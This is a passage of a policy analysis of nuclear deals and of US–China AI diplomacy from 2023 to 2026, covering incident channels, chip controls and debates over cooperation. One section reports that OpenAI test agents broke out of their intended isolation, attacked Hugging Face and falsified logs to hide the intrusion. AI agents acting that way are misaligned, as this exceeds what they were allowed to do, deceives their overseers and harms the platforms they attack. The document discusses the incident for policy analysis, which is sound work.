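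A government might also worry that other states would copy North Korea and Iran. So far, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is only weak reassurance, because few governments have both a nuclear programme advanced enough to bargain with and a reason to risk sanctions or an attack.

### Commitments that do not survive a change of government

Neither agreement was a treaty, so the Senate did not vote to ratify either. In March 2015, while the Iran deal was still being negotiated, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". The next president, Donald Trump, withdrew from the deal in 2018.

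In the model of repeated cooperation, this matters even to a rival that would otherwise comply. Suppose each period is a year, and each presidential election, held every four years, has an even chance of ending the agreement whatever the rival does. Spread evenly over the four years, that is about a 0.84 chance of the agreement surviving each year. If the rival values next year at 0.9 of this year, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to about 0.76 (0.9 × 0.84). To sustain the full agreement in the earlier table, cheating must then be detected within two years instead of six, because the temptation to cheat is the same but the rival has less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

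North Korea's enrichment work fits this account. Hecker and colleagues think it may have been a hedge by a government that was worried about the agreement but did not want to abandon it. The work resumed while Clinton was still president, so Bush's election cannot have caused it. North Korea already had reasons to worry, because Congress had shown little support for the agreement and the reactors were late. But the work also fits a plan to cheat from the start, since a government that never meant to give up the bomb would also have kept enrichment secret while it collected the oil.

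Iran offers better evidence that a rival can prepare for an agreement to fail and still comply with it. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges in storage, as the deal allowed. The head of its atomic energy agency said in 2019 that Iran had also secretly bought spare tubes for the Arak reactor, in case it needed to replace the ones it disabled. Yet Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for a year after the United States left. The stored centrifuges and spare tubes later made it easier for Iran to expand its programme.

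The American withdrawal also made a new deal harder to reach. When President Biden tried to restore the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, which Biden had no power to give. In November 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still asking for guarantees that Washington was serious, according to Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). By then the United States had attacked Iran twice during periods of negotiation.

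Ratification would help, because a president usually faces more political resistance to leaving a treaty, but it offers no certainty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty even though it had ratified it. Another remedy is to follow each concession quickly with a benefit. The oil deliveries worked this way, and most of the oil arrived while North Korea kept the freeze. The reactors were due nine years after the signing, so they depended on two presidential elections and many more votes in Congress.

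### Leaving out missiles and regional conduct

The Iran deal put no limits on missiles or on Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. The Security Council resolution that endorsed it only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. Iran said none of its missiles were designed for this and continued testing them. Critics argued that the deal would help pay for the weapons and groups that most threatened Iran's neighbours. President Obama replied that a nuclear weapon would make Iran more dangerous in all these respects.

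Supporters hoped that the nuclear deal would lead to others. In April 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that negotiations on other subjects might be possible if the nuclear talks went well. In October, before the limits had taken effect, he banned further negotiations with the United States. Iran went on to observe the limits, but no second agreement followed, which counts against the expectation that keeping one agreement leads to another.

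The Trump administration then tried the broader approach. In May 2018 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands, including that Iran end all uranium enrichment, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles and stop supporting armed groups. Iran rejected them. Three years later it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent and had accepted no limits on its missiles. In 2024 it fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel, and in 2026 it attacked both Israel and American bases. The critics were right that the deal left out serious dangers, but their alternative did not control them either. Iran had built up its missiles partly because sanctions kept it from buying a modern air force, so it would probably have demanded very large concessions in return for limiting them.

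Missiles caused similar trouble for the Agreed Framework, which also left them out. North Korea's 1998 missile launch strengthened opposition in Congress and delayed the reactors. It also led the Clinton administration to seek a separate missile agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides were close to a further agreement when Bush won the 2000 election.

The memorandum of June 2026 was much broader than the 2015 deal, as it was meant to end the war on all fronts as well as start nuclear negotiations. It soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Amar Ujala, an Indian newspaper, reported that Iran's demands in late November included an end to the American blockade of its ports, sanctions relief and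 the release of frozen assets. The speaker of Iran's parliament said there would be no talks until Washington met seven conditions. Linking the nuclear question to the strait gave both sides more to trade, but it also meant that a shipping dispute could delay the search for the missing uranium.

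## United States–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. They have since made several promises about AI but have not published a jointly signed text on it. The only record of each promise is either two separate accounts of a meeting or one official's remarks afterwards. The promises concern communication or conduct and do not limit what either country may build.

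On 15 November 2023, at Woodside, near San Francisco, President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold the talks and to restore military contacts that China had cut the year before. Two weeks earlier, both countries had joined the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the European Union. In 2024, each country co-sponsored the other's non-binding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly.

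### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had said that they would not negotiate over export controls or offer technical cooperation. Afterwards each side issued its own statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to lead on global rules. The meeting produced no commitments, and there was no second round before Biden left office.

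Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement in nearly the same words, so there is less doubt about what they agreed to than there is for any later step. They also said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement required little of either side. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and there was no public evidence that China planned to do otherwise. In Kydd's terms, a promise this easy to make is little evidence of whether either side would keep a larger one. The statement also does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, which could mislead the person who decides. Neither side can check the other's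 compliance from outside, because a satellite cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order. Inspectors would need access to the nuclear command system, which neither government would allow.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Both governments also endorsed "strategic stability" at the summit, but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

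The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

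Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gave them senior negotiators who already met regularly. It also meant that a quarrel over tariffs could end the meetings on AI.

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China promised to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel, a line for warning the other government of a dangerous accident or attack. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The table compares the American and Chinese positions.

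| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue |
| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
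| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication mechanism |
| Global rules | Talks must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN should have a central role |

The two accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel. They differ on whether China accepted the new name, which matters little in practice, and on global rules, which neither promise covers. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) paraphrases China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as adding that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The fact sheet's passage on AI contains no such commitment.

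The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said later talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump was more guarded, telling reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

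### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The declaration they signed with President Putin that day dealt with nuclear war and did not limit AI.

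The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about military AI. He described it in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the American government's broadcaster, notes that no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding.

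Bessent's first version could rule out a missile-defence system that fires without waiting for an operator. The second would change little, because people already decide whether to launch major operations. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than the first version and compatible with the second. Xi's published words do not settle the matter, because they call for human control of AI in general and do not mention military operations.

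Even a written version would leave open how much a human must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets, for example, may not control the decision despite taking part in it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits were clear.

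It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times had suggested that the promised exchange might be the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, its results were Xi's general appeal and the understanding Bessent described. The Chinese account mentions neither a separate session on AI nor any progress on the incident channel. China did announce that a new trade board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If a private session on AI took place, neither government seems to have announced a result. The leaders were next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

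| Step | Written record | What it limits | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Two separate statements | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Lima, November 2024 | Matching sentences in two accounts | Handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | No practical way |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese Foreign Ministry's confirmation of a dialogue | Nothing | By whether the talks take place |
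| Washington, September 2026 | American fact sheet and Chinese statement | Nothing; promises a dialogue and a channel | By whether the talks take place and the channel works |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None; one official's interview | Possibly, military action without human involvement | No practical way |

### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the easiest of these promises to test, because each government can send a message and see whether the other answers. But it is of little use if the governments do not know what their own companies' AI systems are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

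Existing rules only partly do this. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to a state office, not to the officials who talk to China. The law counts loss of control of a model as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure only one hour to report a serious cyber incident. But they were written for the victims of attacks, who may not know that an AI agent was involved.

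The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce many minor reports. Chan's would produce fewer, but they would come later, in some cases only after the damage was done.

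Someone must also be able to understand the messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, in either existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. Their first task would be to help the other side stop an attack. They might identify the computers it came from, explain how to recognise the agent's activity and say whether the agent was still running.

A useful warning can reveal secrets. If an agent broke in through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw would help the victim repair it but could also help the other government's hackers. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security therefore applies to warnings as well as inspections. The two governments could reduce it by reporting the addresses and times of an intrusion at once and withholding the details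 of a flaw until its maker had fixed it.

Most incidents do not need to reach the leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Technical staff would then need permission to wake senior officials. They would also need a way to report that they do not yet know whether an incident was deliberate, because the first evidence often does not show this.

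### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that they were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

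| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, unless a company had already noticed and reported it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Someone had attacked an American company |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The attack was probably an accident |
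| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | A detailed explanation |

The last column assumes that the companies immediately told the American government what they knew. If OpenAI had used the full 15 days that California allows, its report would have arrived on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. The California law might not have required a report, since the attack is not known to have injured anyone. China would have had to rely on whatever the companies published, or on its own intelligence.

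The break-in would meet Triolo's threshold, because the agents gained unauthorised access to a platform in the United States, but probably not Chan's. Beijing might still have wanted a warning, since many Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face.

If the agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network on 11 July, and the hospital had noticed and reported the break-in within an hour, Beijing would have known about it nine days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The first message through the channel would have been a question from China, and Washington could only have answered that it did not know. If Chinese investigators had traced the attack to American computers, they might reasonably have suspected the American government.

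A channel for warnings alone would therefore be too narrow. Each government would also need to be able to ask whether an attack came from the other's companies, and the government asked would need the power to make those companies search their records quickly. Even a search made in good faith could give the wrong answer, because the agents had tampered with the logs. Each side would therefore need to be able to correct its earlier messages without the other treating every correction as proof of a lie.

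A government could also falsely describe its own cyberattack as an accident. The other side could look for signs of an accident, such as attacks on unrelated targets in several countries, and ask the government to shut the AI system down. If the attacks continued, its claim would become harder to believe. A false claim about spying would be harder to detect, because a government could steal files, apologise for a runaway agent and keep what it had taken.

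### Military calls that went unanswered

The two countries already have direct emergency telephone lines between their presidents, agreed in 1998, and between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. Their officers also meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998. Unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, it contained no rules for ships and aircraft, but the two countries agreed on voluntary ones in 2014 and 2015.

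These arrangements have worked badly in emergencies. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours after the collision, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to return his calls. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

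Chinese officials may have needed instructions from their leaders before they could discuss a crisis. Beijing also has a political reason to refuse, because it objects to American surveillance near its coast and does not want to make that surveillance safer. In June 2023 China's defence minister said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

China has also cut contacts over disputes unrelated to safety. It cancelled several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. By contrast, American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according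 to a Chinese statement that CBS News describes as "light on details".

The closest precedent for an AI channel is a 2015 agreement on cyberattacks. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would respond to each other's requests for help, and they planned a hotline for problems with those requests. Despite that promise, the regular meetings stopped after 2017.

AI accidents may be easier to discuss than American surveillance flights, since neither government wants its own companies' agents to attack the other country by mistake. But officials could still refuse to answer during a quarrel over Taiwan. The two governments could guard against this by sending written notices to a permanently staffed office that could confirm receipt and pass on technical details without political approval. Frequent test messages would show whether the line still worked. Operators test the hotline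 between Washington and Moscow every hour.

### Chip controls announced before Shenzhen

While the two governments discussed AI risks, the United States was also tightening its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it released new limits on Chinese companies' use of these chips abroad. American rules already restricted shipments of the chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

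Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that sells a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H200s, the best chips China may buy with a licence. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

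Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side in the September talks, and his department also wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau that issued the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI.

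Biden had followed a similar course. His administration tightened chip controls four weeks before the Woodside meeting of 2023 and again 16 days after the Lima statement of 2024. Denying China chips has therefore not prevented the two countries' leaders from talking about AI. It may have limited what they could agree on, since China used the Geneva meeting to complain about the restrictions. It could also explain the lack of news about the November round, though no public evidence connects the two.

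The controls also create a problem for the incident channel. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent running on American chips in Malaysia, a useful warning would identify the computers involved, but it could also reveal that the company had obtained computing power in breach of American rules. The company would then have a reason to stay silent, and Beijing would have a reason not to press it to report. Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce its export controls, but Chinese companies would have to believe that promise before reporting.

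## The dispute over how to deal with China on AI

Most American specialists who wrote about AI talks with China in 2026 wanted the two governments to keep talking. They disagreed about whether the United States should also hold back China's AI progress, share safety methods with it, sign any agreement, or propose that both countries slow down.

### Pressure first

Chris McGuire handled AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon. But he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States and still believes it can catch up. He thinks Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology, and cites its 2024 complaints in Geneva about chip controls. He also thinks nobody could verify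 an agreement made now.

McGuire would limit the talks to safety and combine them with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He estimates that much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want a deal that limited it, even modestly. He expects China to keep its side of the deal because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

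Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, support putting pressure on China but oppose an agreement with it. They say China favours AI arms control because it is behind and because it means to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the rules. They would deny China and its allies chips, software and expertise, and have the United States develop AI as quickly as possible. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote their account of the state of the field, so its factual claims need support from other sources.

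Denying China AI technology does not address dangers that begin in American laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a faster race would leave American companies less time to prevent another accident. McGuire's plan allows for an agreement on such dangers, but only if pressure makes China more willing to accept one.

### How far behind China is

Analysts usually measure China's lag by finding the American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used this method for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with nine sets of problems in five fields, and found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's own results, on tests it had chosen, implied a lag of about two months.

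CAISI's method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the problem is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the problems that the Chinese model had an even chance of solving.

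The lag varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in cyber tasks.

Other estimates are similar. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lead could grow to nine months.

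| Source of estimate | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | About 2 months | Scores on tests chosen by the developer |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | Scores in five fields, including on unpublished tests |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months; 4 in cyber | Age of the American model with similar scores |
| Sullivan, October 2026 | About 6 months | A former official's judgement |
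| 80,000 Hours, November 2026 | 6.5 months | Scores across dozens of tests |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A forecast after new limits on chips and on copying |

President Trump gave no method for his claim of at least a year. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek compares only publicly released models, so it excludes any that companies in either country have not released.

A few months can make a large practical difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, on 41 software flaws. The model never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), describes this as a lag of about six months.

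### Whether a wider lead would create leverage

Tighter controls would have to slow China greatly to produce the lead McGuire wants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027.

Suppose that the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, and that China's lag depends only on computing power. Halving China's supply would then set it back six months, the time the frontier takes to double, and the American lead would grow from eight months to 14. To extend the lead to 18 months, the controls would have to cut China's supply to about a third of what it would otherwise be. To extend it to 24 months, they would have to cut the supply to less than a sixth. McGuire's figures are therefore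 hard to reach through chip controls alone. The United States might also need to stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

The November 2026 chip rule may already have had some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. But China is also making its own chips. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may still buy. Under strict controls, Rhodium expects the ratio to reach 17 by 2030 if China struggles to make chips, but to fall to 5 if it succeeds. If it does, Washington would have only a few years to use its leverage.

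Even a large American lead might not persuade China to negotiate. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. It predicts credible talks on controlling AI only once Beijing has comparable capabilities. Moscow's refusal of a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and its acceptance of one in 1972 support this view. But Moscow signed the test ban in 1963 while it was behind. The test ban did not lock in the American lead in missiles, as a freeze in 1964 would have. If China were far behind, it might likewise accept rules on testing models or limits that fell mainly on the United States, but it would have good reason to refuse a cap that kept it in second place.

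McGuire's plan also keeps export controls out of the AI talks, so China could not earn relief from them. In the 1990s, by contrast, sanctions helped win missile pledges from China because the United States offered to lift them in return. But if Washington did offer relief from export controls, it would give up some of the lead that was supposed to make the deal possible. McGuire answers that limits on American AI would be reward enough.

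That requires the United States to accept such limits when it is furthest ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the lead "as large as possible" so that American companies have room to slow down. But a government that always wants a larger lead will never reach the point where it can bargain. Nixon's conduct in 1969 is not encouraging. The United States was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles, and he forbade his negotiators to propose banning them.

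A wider lead might therefore make China more eager to limit American AI, but the evidence that it would make China accept limits on its own AI is much weaker.

### Exchanging safety methods without a bargain

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two would share information on new threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan also wants Americans to study Chinese regulation, which includes mandatory registration and testing of models.

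Sheehan does not rely on China telling the truth, because he thinks experts who discuss a danger in detail can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about it. He thinks this would stop each government from assuming the worst. He would refuse if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because he doubts that a reluctant company or government would carry them out well.

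In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's approach and add practical rules. Technical officials would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures in critical infrastructure. They would not discuss chip controls, Chinese access to American models, or pressure on China to stop publishing its own models. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the poor results at Geneva partly to the fact that the US sent technical experts while China sent diplomats, so they want both delegations to include senior officials and specialists.

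The weakness of both plans is that they require governments to do only what they already want to do. If competition leads companies in both countries to cut testing short, better test methods will not give them more time to test. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough.

Chinese models have plenty of room for improvement. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing cyberattacks, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. The American government seems willing to try an exchange. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued the new chip rule, so the government was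 pursuing both the exchange that Sheehan favors and the pressure that McGuire favors.

Some research is safer to share than other research. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

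### When sharing a technique pays

Sheehan gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

Let A be the harm you expect from a rival's unsafe models, and C the cost to you of everything its AI enables it to do, both in dollars a year. If the technique cuts A by 25 per cent and raises C by 2 per cent, sharing it pays when

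0.25A > 0.02C, or C < 12.5A.

If A is $10 billion and C is $100 billion, sharing the technique saves $2.5 billion and costs $2 billion. If C is $150 billion, the cost rises to $3 billion, so keeping it secret is better. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Sharing pays if C is below |
|---|---|
| Sheehan's figures | 12.5A |
| The extra capability also makes the remaining accidents 2 per cent worse | 11.75A |
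| There is only a 40 per cent chance that the rival uses the part that improves safety | 5A |
| The gain in capability is really 10 per cent | 2.5A |
| The two sides share ten such techniques | 4.3A |

The last row is lower because each additional technique removes less harm than the one before, while the gains in capability compound. Ten techniques would cut the harm by 94 per cent and raise capability by 22 per cent. A government could therefore be right to share the first technique but not the tenth.

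The calculation leaves out how the rival responds. If the rival trusts its safer models enough to use them a third more widely, the expected harm returns to its original level. The calculation also leaves out what the rival might teach you in return, and it assumes that each extra per cent of capability does the same damage. A small gain could do far more damage if it let a model take over computers it previously could not.

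Nobody knows A or C, and much of the dispute is about their relative size. People who expect AI to determine who wins a war over Taiwan will estimate C to be so high that sharing is almost never worthwhile, while people who fear that an uncontrolled Chinese model could cause a worldwide disaster will estimate A to be much higher.

### What Chinese experts and officials ask for

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing also favours starting with modest steps. He thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for governments to be very open about them soon. He would first extend the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Experts could then break the decision to use nuclear weapons into steps and identify the danger of using AI at each one. He considers a complete ban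 on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

In civilian AI, Sun wants the two countries to jointly assess dangers, including loss of control and terrorist use, and to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" rather than only as competitors. He does not mention chip controls, the subject Chinese officials raised at Geneva. Talks on his terms would avoid this dispute, which is the hardest one, but the governments might not be able to keep it off the agenda.

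China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks in a post in early September. The United States should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and it should show that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The second condition is awkward for American officials who want China to restrict its models while the rules for American companies remain secret or voluntary.

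Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which researchers agreed on five "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human control. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019 and compiled a glossary of AI terms. But the American researchers who attend such meetings have little contact with policymakers in Washington. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, so it is harder for Americans to tell whether their Chinese counterparts are speaking for themselves.

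### Slowing down or stopping

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to discuss how fast companies should develop AI. It appeared shortly before the September talks, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for international efforts to control the pace. It argues that AI safety research needs time more than money or chips, and that China's leaders have a selfish reason to listen, because they probably believe they can control Chinese companies but not an American one that rushes out a dangerous model.

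The think tank did not expect a treaty, but it wanted the United States and China to set up an emergency line, define a "genuine security threat", create a working group on pace, commit to publishing research on controlling AI, and issue a joint presidential statement. It suggested opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. It also argued that the United States could gain by publishing its safety research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might use it in models that people download around the world. But anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so the research would do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse.

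The September promises included a line and regular talks but did not mention the pace of AI development. Bessent had already rejected a pause that month, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but it does not apply to a pause by both countries. A better objection to a joint slowdown is that nobody has defined a unit in which each government could measure the other's pace.

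Others think only a binding halt would be enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

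The draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be monitored. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s where inspectors could monitor it. The draft would also stop research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods make a limit on calculations less effective. If researchers cut the calculations needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as many calculations.

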